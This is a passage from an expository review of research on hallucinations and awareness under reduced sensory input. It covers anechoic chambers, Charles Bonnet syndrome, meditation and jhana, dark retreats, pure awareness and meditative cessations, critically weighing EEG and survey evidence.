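Silence also produces phantom perceptions. In 1953, Heller and Bergman put 80 adults with normal hearing in a soundproof room for about five minutes, and 94 percent heard sounds such as buzzing or ringing. For *Tinnitus aurium in persons with normal hearing* (2008), researchers had 53 young adults spend two four-minute sessions in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb almost all sound. The chamber was empty the first time. The second time it contained a loudspeaker that never played anything, to see whether suggestion would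 make people hear more. In the first session 83 percent heard something, and in the second 92 percent did. Suggestion may therefore have added a little, but most people heard sounds without the loudspeaker. (They did know that they were in a study of hearing.)

Neither account is needed to explain such quick effects. The ear and the auditory nerve are active even in silence, and blood flow and breathing make real sounds, which everyday noise covers up. Without that noise, people may simply notice what was already there, as they notice their heartbeat in a floatation tank.

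That explanation works less well for faces or a sense that someone is present. The 2009 deprivation study described earlier also used an anechoic chamber, which was dark. Mason and Brady chose 19 participants who scored very high or very low on hallucination-proneness, the tendency to have hallucination-like experiences in everyday life. The high scorers, who reported more distortion, may have a more excitable cortex, give more weight to expectations, or be more willing to call a vague impression a perception. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and it had no control group that spent the same time outside the chamber.

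Age may matter too. Among the 30 people aged 18 to 50 tested by Shenyan and colleagues, older participants saw more in the Ganzfeld (r = 0.43) but not in flickering light. The researchers suggest that people rely more on predictions as they age, but they did not measure anyone's expectations.

### Hallucinations after sight loss

In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his grandfather, an 89-year-old magistrate who saw people, birds and buildings after cataract surgery. Doctors now use the name Charles Bonnet syndrome for visual hallucinations in people who have lost sight but are otherwise mentally well. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) cites a combined estimate that 19.7 percent of people with significant visual impairment have it. The images often look sharp even to patients whose real vision is blurred. Most patients know the images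 are not real, though up to 60 percent are confused at first.

These figures also show that most people who lose sight do not develop the syndrome. Altieri and Battaglini conclude that loss of input is necessary but not sufficient. To find out what else matters, researchers have to compare patients who hallucinate with patients whose sight is equally poor but who don't hallucinate.

daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, made that comparison with 19 hallucinating patients and 18 others of similar age and eyesight. If the gain account is right, the hallucinating patients should have lower phosphene thresholds. Their median was 73 percent of the machine's maximum output, against 78 percent in the comparison group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16), and only 29 people contributed usable thresholds. Among the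 hallucinating patients, those with lower thresholds had more severe hallucinations (r = −0.62), though not more frequent ones.

Altieri and Battaglini take this correlation as a sign that the visual cortex is unstable rather than too excitable, but a low threshold indicates high excitability. The evidence for instability is a separate finding that thresholds varied more among the hallucinating patients. However, this is variation between people rather than within one person over time.

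The visual cortex of the hallucinating patients also responded less to visual stimulation in the scanner. Opening the eyes reduced alpha power by a median of 34 percent in the comparison group but only 11 percent in the hallucinating group. daSilva Morgan and colleagues suggest that these patients' cortex is already active at rest, which leaves less room for change. This is plausible, but a cortex that simply responds weakly would give the same scan results.

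In *How do the blind 'see'?*, Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020) recorded brain activity in three blind or nearly blind patients as they reported their hallucinations in a scanner. The researchers then turned the reports into films and showed them to 13 sighted people. In the sighted group, activity in the early visual areas rose at about the time a picture appeared. In the patients, it began to rise more than two scans before they reported an image. This build-up was strongest in the early visual areas, weaker further along the visual pathway, and absent when the patients imagined things on cue.

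We would expect this pattern if random activity in the early visual areas set off the hallucinations. But the build-up could partly reflect slow reporting, and when the researchers timed the films by the sighted viewers' own button presses, the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.056). One of the three patients also saw a new image about every four seconds, and because the scanner's signal takes several seconds to rise and fall, some of her activity "before" an image probably belonged to earlier images.

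### Telling the accounts apart

The two accounts differ on what happens when the brain gives more weight to signals from the senses. On the prediction account, hallucinations should become rarer, because the evidence that nothing is there counts for more. If amplified noise from the early visual areas causes hallucinations, the extra weight could make them more common.

One way to test this is through acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that seems to strengthen sensory signals relative to expectations. Altieri and Battaglini report that drugs that block acetylcholine sometimes worsen hallucinations in Charles Bonnet syndrome, while drugs that increase it have helped in some case reports. This favours the prediction account, but case reports are weak evidence because the syndrome comes and goes by itself.

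Other researchers have tried to create expectations directly by repeatedly pairing two stimuli, such as a picture and a faint tone, until some people hear the tone when they see only the picture. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports that this happens more in people with a history of hallucinations, and uses statistical models to link it to people giving extra weight to their expectations. These experiments show that expectation can produce false perceptions, but not that it does so in a dark room. Some people may also just be more willing to say they heard something.

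The prediction account also has conflicting versions. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes some evidence that hallucinations involve unusually strong expectations and some that they involve unusually weak ones. If either finding can support the account, researchers need to specify in advance which one they expect in people deprived of input.

A more direct experiment would change expectation and excitability separately. Researchers could blindfold people for several days, measure their phosphene thresholds each day, and play voices to half of them and traffic sounds to the rest. If people saw more as their thresholds fell, whatever they heard, that would support the gain account. If the voices group mainly saw faces and the traffic group mainly saw cars, expectation must be shaping the images. Brain scans that separate the layers of the cortex could also help, because signals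 from the eyes and signals from higher areas mostly arrive in different layers. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* proposes this approach for psychosis.

Rising excitability and learned knowledge most likely both matter. In Reichert and colleagues' network, rising excitability determined when false images appeared, and their content came from what the network had learned. Versions without the top layer, which learned whole shapes, never produced images of objects. This combination fits the evidence on deprivation lasting days or years better than either account alone, but it doesn't yet explain what people see and hear in the first few minutes.

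### More imagery, more consciousness?

Seeing more does not make a person more conscious overall, just as someone looking at a crowded street is no more conscious than someone looking at a blank wall. *The Charles Bonnet syndrome* (1991) reviewed 64 published cases in which people had complex hallucinations without any disturbance of normal consciousness. The hallucinations added content to their experience but did not make them more awake or better at noticing their surroundings.

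Imagery is also an unreliable sign of arousal, because it could increase when alertness either falls or rises. Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome often hallucinate when they are drowsy. *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* (Lindahl, Kaplan and colleagues, 2014) describes some meditators who see lights when they are highly concentrated.

Imagery also complicates the distinction between connected and disconnected consciousness. One of the blindfolded men took a walk outside and saw rows of dirt and pebbles with a small stream running between them. His brain generated this scene without input from his eyes, but he was still connected to the world through the ground he felt under his feet and the sounds he heard around him.

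## What happens when meditators withdraw attention from the senses?

A floatation tank blocks most sound before it reaches the ear, whereas a meditator tries to stop attending to sounds that still reach the brain, such as bells or birdsong. If these sounds fade from experience, the brain must be handling them differently.

Most meditators withdraw attention from their senses and also reduce sensory input by closing their eyes, sitting still and choosing quiet places. An effect of meditation could therefore come from either the change in attention or the reduced input.

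### Yoga, jhana and dark retreats

*Pratyahara* is the Sanskrit name for sense withdrawal in yoga. In the *Yoga Sutras*, aphorisms attributed to the Indian sage Patanjali, it is the fifth of eight parts of practice, after posture and breath control and before concentration. Translations vary, but the main aphorism describes the senses as letting go of their objects and following the mind. A traditional commentary compares them to bees that fly up and settle with their leader. The claim is that a person who can quiet the mind no longer has to control each sense separately, not that the eyes and ears stop working.

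The *jhanas* are a series of Buddhist states of absorption in which attention settles so firmly on one object that other things fade. The early jhanas are joyful, and the later ones are calmer and emptier. *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to enter the first jhana. The meditator attends to the breath at the nostrils until the physical sensations weaken and an inner light or image, the *nimitta*, takes their place. The meditator then enters the jhana by becoming absorbed in the nimitta.

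Buddhists disagree about how much sensory awareness should fade in jhana, a state of deep meditative absorption. In one early discourse, the teacher Alara Kalama sits by a road while five hundred carts pass, and he neither sees nor hears them although he is awake and conscious. Some modern teachers require something close to this, while others accept a lighter state in which sounds stay in the background. Two studies of jhana may therefore be about different states.

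Tibetan dark retreats also remove light, for up to 49 days. People on these retreats see lights and sometimes whole scenes. Lindahl and colleagues explain that in Dzogchen, a Tibetan tradition, advanced practitioners examine such lights to recognise how the mind constructs what it sees, and don't value the visions for their own sake.

### Lights seen in meditation

Lindahl and colleagues interviewed 28 American Buddhist meditators, whom they found through personal contacts. Each had had a meditation experience that was significant, unexpected or difficult, or that came with physical or psychological changes. The interviewers first asked only what the person's experience with meditation had been, and avoided leading questions. Nine people brought up lights. They had practised for five years on average before the lights appeared, and none had been on a dark retreat.

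The researchers sorted the lights into two classes. Discrete lights were small and distinct, such as coloured globes, white spots or "Christmas lights". Patterned or diffuse lights affected a wider area, which might shimmer, break into particles or grow brighter. One man saw a "curtain of light" while meditating in a dark room, and it was gone when he opened his eyes.

Buddhist texts contain similar descriptions. *The Path of Purification*, a fifth-century manual, lists a star, a cluster of gems and the moon's disk among the forms the nimitta can take. A commentary on the tantras, a later body of Indian ritual texts, describes a mirage followed by smoke, fireflies, a lamp's glow and finally a clear moonlit sky. Some traditions treat these lights as a sign of good concentration, while Burmese teachers warn that they can lead meditators astray, and Zen teachers recommend ignoring them.

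The similarities suggest that the old descriptions record real experiences. They don't show what caused those experiences, because spots, mist and brightness are common in many kinds of simple hallucination, including those of people with eye disease.

The participants may also have known what to expect, as nearly half of the 28 were meditation teachers. Lindahl and colleagues think this had little influence, because American books on Buddhist meditation rarely mention lights and only one participant explicitly connected the lights with Buddhist theory. But two participants do so in the published excerpts. One man said his experiences were "all talked about in the developing of concentration", and another assigned his to a recognised stage of the path.

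### Is meditation a kind of sensory deprivation?

Lindahl and colleagues argue that it is, in three steps:

1. Meditators reduce sights, sounds, movement and company, especially on retreat.
2. Concentrating on the breath suppresses signals from the other senses. Alpha waves get stronger in parts of the cortex that handle irrelevant information, which the researchers take as a sign of this suppression.
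3. Visual cells raise their gain in response, and the meditator sees their spontaneous firing as light.

In support, they note that seven of the nine participants linked their lights to periods of stronger concentration. They also cite two studies in which meditators who did not practise with visual objects could detect fainter visual stimuli than they could before, or than other people could.

The argument is weakest between the second and third steps. Turning attention away from sight reduces some of the brain's responses to light but doesn't silence the visual cortex, and nobody has shown that the reduction is large enough to make cells adjust. The adjustment also takes hours to days, which could fit a long retreat, but four of the nine people saw lights during ordinary daily practice.

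Closed eyes are a simpler explanation for some of the lights. Most of the Army's control soldiers saw things during half an hour in the dark without meditating. Meditators spend far longer with their eyes closed and practise noticing small changes in experience. Lights seen with open eyes need another explanation. Afterimages from a fixed gaze are one possibility, and Lindahl and colleagues recommend that future studies control for them.

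They consider sleep unlikely, because participants mentioned the lights together with concentration and never with drowsiness. But the man who saw the curtain of light said the same brightness often came while he was asleep. He also had dreams so vivid that he would walk around his cabin for ten or fifteen minutes before realising he was still dreaming.

In a fair test, researchers would have people sit with their eyes closed for the same length of time, some concentrating on the breath and others listening to a story, and measure their phosphene thresholds before and after. If concentration itself raises excitability, thresholds should fall further in the meditators than in the listeners.

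### Yogis, Zen monks and repeated clicks

Early researchers tested sense withdrawal by trying to disturb people who were meditating. They looked for alpha blocking, in which a relaxed person's alpha waves briefly weaken or disappear after a sudden noise. If the noise repeats, the response normally fades, which psychologists call habituation.

In 1961, Anand, Chhina and Singh reported on yogis in India who were practising *samadhi*, or deep absorption. They exposed two of the yogis to bright light, loud bangs, a vibrating tuning fork and a hot glass tube. These stimuli blocked the yogis' alpha waves when they were not meditating, but not when they were. Two others kept a hand in near-freezing water for about 45 minutes, and their alpha waves also stayed steady.

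Kasamatsu and Hirai reported a different result from Japan in 1966. They played a click every 15 seconds to experienced Zen monks and to people who did not meditate. The non-meditators soon habituated, but the last clicks interrupted the monks' alpha waves for about as long as the first.

These results seemed to match the two traditions closely. The yogis had apparently withdrawn their attention from the outside world, while the monks responded to every click as if it were new. But each result came from only a few people, and alpha varies a lot between individuals.

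Becker and Shapiro tried to reproduce both findings in 1981 with a larger sample. They tested 30 experienced meditators, ten each from Zen, yoga and Transcendental Meditation, in which people silently repeat a mantra. They also tested 20 non-meditators, telling half to attend to the clicks and half to ignore them. Alpha blocking habituated in every group, with no clear difference between groups. The skin's electrical response to the clicks also habituated in every group.

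Becker and Shapiro's meditators were probably less advanced than the yogis and monks, so some masters might still be able to do what the early papers describe. But their result means that the contrast between yoga and Zen is not established. Even a yogi whose alpha never blocks may still hear the bang, because alpha is only an indirect sign of what a person experiences.

### An unexpected vowel

Later researchers averaged the brain's response over many sounds, which reveals much smaller effects. The review *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation* describes a study that compared counting breaths with identifying tones. Two parts of the response to the tones, called N2 and P3, were smaller during breath counting. This is expected, since anyone who counts breaths pays less attention to tones. But P3 changed more between the two tasks in meditators than in people who had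 never meditated, so practice may improve control over how fully the brain processes a sound.

Another part of the response, the mismatch negativity, appears when a sound breaks a pattern. It occurs even when people are reading, so it doesn't depend on deliberate listening. Mago and colleagues cite three studies in which it was larger with focused meditation, and a 2022 study that found no difference between meditation and watching a silent film.

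Their own experiment is the most direct test of how outside sounds are processed during jhana. Ten practitioners, with an average of 8,820 hours of meditation, took part during the last four days of a ten-day retreat. In each session they spent 25 minutes in silence, either in jhana or in ordinary mindfulness of breathing, then continued for 12 minutes while vowels played. Most sequences alternated, as in A-O-A-O-A, but one in five ended on the wrong vowel, as in A-O-A-O-O. The wrong vowel repeated the one before it, so a larger response to it could not come from a change in the sound itself.

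Participants reported that their senses faded more in jhana than in mindfulness, and faded further with each of the four jhanas they practised. Mago and colleagues had therefore predicted a smaller mismatch response in jhana, but concluded that it was larger.

The evidence for a larger response is thin. The two tests the researchers had specified in advance, at one electrode, found no significant difference (p = 0.24 and p = 0.09). The difference became significant when they averaged four electrodes (p = 0.037) and barely significant when they searched the whole scalp (p = 0.049). They had expected a smaller response because the senses fade in jhana. After finding a larger one, they explained it as a sign that the brain was near "criticality", a balance between order and chaos that makes it more sensitive to disturbance.

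A more cautious conclusion is that there is no sign of a weaker response. That counts against the idea that jhana blocks sound early in the brain's processing, as sleep may do. The sense that sounds fade probably depends on later processing, or on what people notice and remember. Mago and colleagues did not report whether participants consciously heard the wrong vowels, so the experiment can't show that their brains detected sounds they were unaware of.

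### Brain activity during jhana

In the silent part of the same sessions, Mago and colleagues found weaker alpha in jhana than in mindfulness. Under Lindahl and colleagues' argument, alpha should be stronger in jhana, because deeper concentration should suppress the other senses more. However, both practices involved concentration, and alpha might be higher in both than at rest. The nimitta is also a kind of visual object, so concentrating on it could engage the visual cortex.

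Signal diversity was higher in jhana, and the EEG spectrum was flatter. Both changes are the reverse of what usually happens as people lose consciousness, which suggests that meditators can lose touch with their senses without becoming less awake. Gamma activity, above about 30 hertz, also increased. But slight tension in the scalp or face adds electrical activity at the same frequencies, which could raise gamma, flatten the spectrum and increase diversity. The researchers removed noisy stretches by eye but did not use the standard method for separating muscle activity from brain activity.

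Brain scans of meditators have given inconsistent results for the sensory areas. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013) reported that one practitioner had less activity in the visual and auditory cortex during jhana than at rest. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025) reported scans of 20 practitioners as they moved through eight jhanas. Compared with control tasks, the study found less local synchrony in the front of the brain and more in the areas for vision, touch and movement.

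These results may not conflict. Local synchrony measures how closely signals at neighbouring points in the brain rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues treat it as an index of activity, but it can increase without any increase in activity. The control tasks were counting down from 10,000 in fives and recalling the past week. Both rely on the front of the brain, so the decrease there may have occurred partly because the meditators weren't counting or remembering.

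A trend from the first jhana to the eighth could also come from lying in the scanner for longer, because participants always went through the jhanas in the same order, over about 34 minutes on average. Drowsiness can also strengthen slow fluctuations in the sensory areas, and the researchers recorded no EEG to check for it. But most participants pressed a button at each transition, so they can't have been soundly asleep for long.

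The 2019 EEG study *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* found stranger activity, including very slow waves and bursts of spikes resembling those in epilepsy. None of its participants would have claimed mastery of jhana, and an earlier pilot had found no clear EEG pattern for each stage. Mago and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were personally invited by their retreat teacher, who also co-wrote the paper. This makes it more likely that they could do the practice, but it also means they shared one teacher's account of what jhana should feel like.

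### Days in complete darkness

Few studies have measured the effects of dark retreats, and the best-documented version is Czech rather than Tibetan. In Czech "dark therapy", clients usually spend several days alone in a dark room, with a daily visit from a therapist or guide. Malůš, Kupka and Dostál (2016), in *Prožívaná životní smysluplnost, všímavost a sebehodnocení v kontextu omezené zevní stimulace*, followed 37 paying clients with little or no experience of meditation who spent seven days in a windowless house.

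The clients filled in questionnaires a week before the stay and three weeks after it. Their average mindfulness score rose from 138.6 to 153.9, and scores for self-esteem and meaning in life also rose. There was no comparison group, such as people spending a week in a lit room with the same therapist visits, so we can't tell whether darkness made the clients more mindful without meditation. The rise could also have come from a week's rest, from up to 45 minutes a day with a therapist, or from the clients' expectations, since they had paid for something they hoped would help.

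For *Sensing the darkness*, Nenadalová (2025) interviewed 12 people about their experiences of dark therapy. They described unusual perceptions and psychologically difficult periods. Those who came to feel in control could actively explore the darkness, and what they perceived was related to their expectations, beliefs and cultural background. Guides could also influence the experience, but clients learned only from those they regarded as prestigious.

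Doctrine seems to shape the visions of Buddhist practitioners in the same way. In Tricycle's *dark meditation*, a practitioner coming out of 49 days of darkness describes spheres of rainbow light containing buddhas and teachers of the lineage. The blindfolded volunteers in the previous section saw marble buildings and Elvis Presley. Darkness may produce the light in both cases, and training may influence what people see in it or how they describe it. Later interviews can't separate these two effects of training, because a person who has learned to recognise a buddha in a glowing shape may remember seeing a buddha.

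Recordings made during the retreat would help. In *Sensory and Social Deprivation During a 3-day Dark Retreat* (March 2026), Morris, Bedows and colleagues announced plans to record ten people's sleep with an EEG headband and to measure how their brains respond to their own heartbeats. Sleep recordings are especially important because people in constant darkness, like the Army's isolated soldiers, can't always tell whether they are awake.

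### Psychotic-like and mystical experiences

Some people have disturbing experiences in connection with meditation. In *Differential relationship between meditation methods and psychotic-like and mystical experiences*, Palmer, Kadri and colleagues (2024) surveyed 613 meditators on 50 techniques and on psychotic-like experiences in daily life, such as hearing voices or feeling persecuted. People who used "null-directed" methods, which aim at a state empty of content, reported more of these experiences. In a smaller group who answered further questions, people who used these methods also reported more mystical experiences, such as a sense of unity with everything.

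The five techniques that Palmer and colleagues used to represent null-directed methods included chanting, humming and visualising a deity, which fill the mind with sounds and images. This result is therefore weak evidence that emptying the mind of sensation has risks. The correlations for individual techniques are more useful.

| Technique | Correlation with psychotic-like experiences |
|---|---|
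| Opening oneself to blessings and inspiration | 0.24 |
| Contemplating a question such as "Who am I?" | 0.23 |
| Trying to feel one's heartbeat | 0.21 |
| Gazing at a wall and observing oneself doing nothing | 0.18 |
| Visualising a deity and merging with it | 0.14 |
| Continuous humming | 0.09 |
| Attending to the breath at the nose | −0.05 |
| Attending to the breath in the abdomen | −0.11 |

Wall-gazing, the technique most like a Ganzfeld, correlates positively with these experiences. But attending to the breath, which is central to Lindahl and colleagues' argument, has almost no correlation with them, or a slightly negative one. All the correlations are weak, and even the largest accounts for less than 6 percent of the variation between people.

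The survey also can't show what happens during meditation, because a wording error spoiled the question about it. People who meditated for spiritual reasons reported more psychotic-like experiences even after the researchers controlled for technique, so people with unusual experiences may be drawn to certain practices. The participants thought meditation made such experiences less likely. Many joined the survey through a meditation app, which people harmed by meditation may have stopped using.

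Few participants had severe symptoms. Only 16 scored above 50, the threshold clinicians use to look for undiagnosed psychosis, and the average was just under 30. Among the 155 people who gave enough information, the link with null-directed methods was stronger in those with a family history of psychosis. Palmer and colleagues also cite reports of psychotic episodes in meditators with no personal or family history. Individual cases can't establish that meditation was the cause, particularly when they follow an intensive retreat, where people may also be short of sleep and cut off from friends who would notice something was wrong.

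## Can awareness continue when meditation removes nearly all its content?

As sights, sounds and thoughts fade in deep meditation, some practitioners report staying wide awake with almost nothing present except awareness itself, a state called pure awareness. Others report a cessation, in which experience stops altogether and then starts again. People describe both as "emptiness", even though someone in a cessation, if the report is accurate, is not conscious at all.

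An empty mind is also different from what some traditions mean by pure awareness. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* (Josipovic and Miskovic, 2020) distinguishes deep absorption, in which content and arousal both fall, from nondual awareness, which knows itself without dividing experience into a subject and an object. Traditional texts compare nondual awareness to a mirror that stays the same whatever thoughts and sights it reflects. On this view, a person could have nondual awareness in a busy street, and silence may only make it easier to notice.

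### What 1,403 meditators reported

In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) surveyed meditators in 57 countries online about their experiences of pure awareness. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, emailed the survey to committed practitioners, who passed it on, and a later call went out on social media. Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. The median age was 52, about half the participants were women, and 77 percent meditated regularly. The most common practices were Vipassana (44 percent) and Zen (35 percent).

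Each participant chose one experience of pure awareness and answered 92 questions about it, mostly by moving a slider between 0 and 100. Gamma and Metzinger then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They settled on twelve groups, or factors.

| Factor | Example of what the questions asked about |
|---|---|
| Time, effort and desire | Noticing time pass |
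| Peace, bliss and silence | Feeling relaxed |
| Self-knowledge, autonomous cognizance and insight | An experience that seemed to know itself |
| Wakeful presence | A sense of "now" |
| Pure awareness in dream and sleep | Whether it happened in dreamless sleep |
| Luminosity | Brightness that was not visual |
| Thoughts and feelings | Thoughts, mental images and emotions |
| Emptiness and non-egoic self-awareness | A void |
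| Sensory perception in body and space | Seeing nearby objects |
| Touching world and self | The whole body touching the world and being touched by it |
| Mental agency | Knowing that one could direct one's attention |
| Witness consciousness | A passive observer |

Each factor is one way the experiences differed, so the factors together don't describe a single state. For example, some people had more thoughts or saw more of the room than others. Ratings were highest for relaxation and wellbeing and lowest for pain.

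Gamma and Metzinger use "full absorption" for an episode in which pure awareness is the only thing a person can report afterwards. They did not limit their survey to such episodes, because they wanted to allow for pure awareness alongside thoughts and perceptions. The survey is therefore better evidence of what meditators mean by "pure awareness" than of whether awareness ever occurs alone.

The twelve factors are also tentative. They account for 44 percent of the variation in the answers, and the usual statistical rules gave anything from four to fourteen factors. Gamma and Metzinger chose twelve partly because that number separated features they considered distinct. To check reliability, they included two almost identical questions about a non-visual "radiance". Only about half the participants answered both questions within ten points of each other.

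### Does "contentless" mean that there is no content?

Philosophers disagree about whether an experience can have no content at all. In *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018) call the possibility very controversial, though they accept that some states may lack ordinary content.

Much of the modern debate began in 1978, when Steven Katz, a scholar of religion, argued that no mystical experience is free of the mystic's tradition. A Buddhist who has trained for years to realise emptiness and a Christian who has trained to meet God bring different concepts and expectations. According to Katz, these shape the experience itself as well as the mystic's later description of it.

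In *The Problem of Pure Consciousness* (1990), Robert Forman, another scholar of religion, argued that Katz's account of how concepts shape experience doesn't cover people who are awake but experiencing nothing in particular, because concepts then have nothing to shape. Forman added that many contemplative techniques work by getting people to let go of their concepts for a while, so years of training need not fill the mind with doctrine.

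Forman reported that he had been meditating alone all morning when someone knocked on his door. He heard the knock clearly and realised that for some time before it he had not been aware of anything in particular. He had no sense of having just woken up, so he concluded that he had been awake all along.

Forman's logical point seems right, but it matters only if contentless events happen. Katz's supporters can also reply that expectation could lead a person into such a state and influence how they interpret it afterwards, even if it has no influence during the state itself.

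In *Evidence synthesis indicates contentless experiences in meditation are neither truly contentless nor identical*, Woods, Windt and Carter compared what experts in Shamatha, Transcendental Meditation and Stillness Meditation have written about the experiences that scholars call contentless. The descriptions were broadly similar but differed on at least four features, mainly in that attention is much steadier and more vivid in Shamatha, a Buddhist concentration practice. They also included plenty of content, such as wakefulness, calm, joy and a sense of freedom. Woods and colleagues conclude that many, and perhaps most, of these experiences are not truly contentless.

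This is good evidence against the idea that every tradition leads to the same blank state. It supports Katz less than it first appears to, because the differences need not come from doctrine; Josipovic and Miskovic point out that techniques differ too. In one Tibetan practice, for example, meditators hold their breath and concentrate on precise points inside the body, whereas in mindfulness practice they breathe naturally.

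Forman could also object that a person is not aware *of* calm or wakefulness in the way they are aware of a sound. The dispute is then partly about the word "content". If it covers everything a person is conscious of, feelings of calm and of being awake both count.

Metzinger takes a position between the two. He proposes that the brain keeps a model of its own arousal in order to regulate it, and that this model may be all a person experiences when everything else fades (Srinivasan, 2020, *Consciousness Without Content*). The model seems empty because it represents alertness rather than an object, but it is still a kind of content. This would explain why meditators so often say they felt wide awake.

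### Could anyone remember an empty state?

Metzinger also asks how a person can later remember having been in a state that included no sense of self or time, or how long it lasted. People usually recall an episode by what happened, where and when, and an empty state provides none of these.

Forman's story shows the difficulty. He noticed a gap, had no feeling of waking up after it, and inferred that he had been conscious during it, which is not exactly the same as remembering an empty state. But someone who nods off for a few seconds may not have a feeling of waking up either.

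One reply draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who held that each moment of experience retains a trace of the one just past, which is why we hear a melody and not separate notes. Srinivasan mentions a proposal that people could recognise the absence of self and objects through this trace. A meditator might then notice the emptiness just as it ended. That could support a report about the last moment or two, but hardly one about several minutes.

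A better reply is that the state had some content. A meditator who felt alert or calm had something to remember. This answers the objection for experiences with very little content, the kind Woods and colleagues mostly found, but not for anyone who claims to remember an experience with no content at all.

Failing to remember anything is just as ambiguous. Josipovic and Miskovic describe "white dreams", in which people wake feeling that they were dreaming but can't recall any content. White dreams made up about 30 percent of the dreams in one set of diaries. Some researchers think these dreams had faint content and others think they had almost none, but many could be dreams whose content people forgot.

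### Brain activity during pure awareness

If people can be awake with a nearly empty mind, their brain activity should differ from that of people who are thinking and from that of people who are dozing. Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation*, looked for such differences in EEG recordings from 50 people, eight of whom had never meditated. They recorded each person resting and reading, then meditating in their usual way for 20 to 30 minutes. Four tasks of two minutes each followed, all with eyes closed:

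- staying empty of all thought ("thoughtless emptiness")
- being as present as possible in the room
- concentrating on a spot in the middle of the forehead
- visualising a stream of energy that ran through the body and connected earth and sky

The main analysis covered 30 experienced meditators with an average of 6,498 hours of practice. During thoughtless emptiness, their slow delta and theta waves were weaker than at rest. Alpha and beta activity was weaker than when they tried to be present, and gamma was weaker than when they concentrated on the forehead. Delta and theta normally increase as people fall asleep, so Hinterberger and colleagues conclude that the meditators' brain activity had decreased without them becoming drowsy.

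The pattern may have little to do with emptiness, though. Delta and theta were also weaker than at rest during the other meditation tasks, and thoughtless emptiness did not differ significantly from visualising the stream of energy, a task that fills the mind with imagery. The researchers recorded the resting state only once, before the long meditation, so some of the decrease may have been left over from that session. Going two minutes without a thought is also difficult, and the evidence that participants managed it is their own reports afterwards.

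*Content-Free Awareness* (Winter, LeVan and colleagues, 2020) describes one man in much more detail. He was a co-author of the paper, a 56-year-old former physician who had spent 21 years as a Buddhist monk and over 50,000 hours meditating. The researchers recorded his EEG while scanning his brain, first during five minutes of rest and later during 30 minutes of meditation.

On a ten-point scale, he rated the amount of mental content at 8 for rest and 2 for the meditation as a whole. His rating for the experience of time and space fell from 9 to 1. In an interview afterwards, he said the state had deepened gradually and that in the last few minutes he had no thoughts, sensations or sense of self. He had not even heard the scanner. He described what remained as a "clear, aware openness".

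Winter and colleagues therefore treated the last five minutes as content-free awareness and compared them with rest and with minutes 11 to 15 of the meditation. Alpha dropped sharply, but most of the drop occurred by the middle of the session. Theta rose strongly only in the last five minutes. Coupling between the auditory cortex and a network that directs attention also weakened, which fits his report that he stopped hearing the noise. The researchers suggest that sustained attention had cut him off from both his senses and his thoughts, leaving a dreamless form of disconnected consciousness.

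That is a plausible reading of an unusual recording, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. They had expected alpha to increase and connections within the attention network to weaken, but alpha fell and the connections strengthened. The last five minutes also differ from the rest of the session simply because they came last. Falling alpha and rising theta can indicate drowsiness, but Winter and colleagues saw no signs of sleep in the EEG, and the meditator was breathing faster than at rest, whereas people dozing off usually don't.

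Srinivasan points out that the two sets of EEG results don't match. Compared with rest, theta was weaker in the group and stronger in the former monk, while alpha fell sharply in him but did not clearly change in the group. The difference could come from the length of the meditation, the traditions or peculiarities of the former monk's brain.

Melanie Boly, a neurologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, started instead from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to causal structure and so implies that a cortex could support experience while almost inactive. According to *Neural Correlates of Pure Consciousness*, a project page by the funder Tiny Blue Dot, her team hopes to show that people can be vividly conscious while most of the neurons that support consciousness fire only at a low background rate.

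In a 2024 preprint, *Neural correlates of pure presence*, Boly and colleagues reported EEG recordings of experienced Vajrayana and Zen meditators in what they call "pure presence", a vivid, luminous experience without objects, thoughts or self. Gamma activity was lower during pure presence than when the meditators' minds wandered, and delta activity was much lower than in dreamless sleep. This fits the theory's prediction, but many other theories would also predict less activity when less is going on in the mind. Weak gamma on the scalp also doesn't show that the cortex is nearly silent, because EEG mostly picks up activity synchronized across many cells, and relaxing the muscles of the face and scalp lowers gamma too.

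In larger comparisons, it is hard to choose what the control group should do. *Distilling the neurophenomenological signatures of pure awareness during Transcendental Meditation* (2025) compared 33 experienced practitioners with matched controls who counted silently. The practitioners reported stronger pure awareness, and its strength varied more, however many years they had practised. The irregularity of the EEG over time and the overall shape of its spectrum were among the features that best distinguished the groups. But counting takes effort, so those differences may reflect the counting as much as the awareness.

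Researchers still have no EEG pattern that identifies pure awareness, and depend on meditators to tell them when it happened.

### Cessations that last a few seconds

Most cessations last only seconds. Theravada Buddhists call them *nirodha*, a Pali word, and practitioners often report feeling blissful, clear-headed or reset afterward. An early EEG study of six cessations in two people found that gamma activity was more synchronized across the brain. Most of the later evidence comes from one man, the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, who co-wrote the papers about him.

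Ingram had meditated for an estimated 23,110 hours. He recorded 29 sessions with his eyes closed, wearing a cap with 19 electrodes. During each cessation, his eyes fluttered and he made a large involuntary blink, which the researchers used to locate the cessation in the recording. In one session he also pressed a button after each of seven cessations. The median time from blink to button press was 3.6 seconds, which the researchers treat as the typical length of a cessation. But that includes the time he needed to notice the cessation and press the button, so the cessations may have been shorter.

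After each session Ingram graded his cessations for clarity. The researchers analysed 37 of the 46 with the top grade and compared them with 27 stretches of the same sessions that were far from any cessation.

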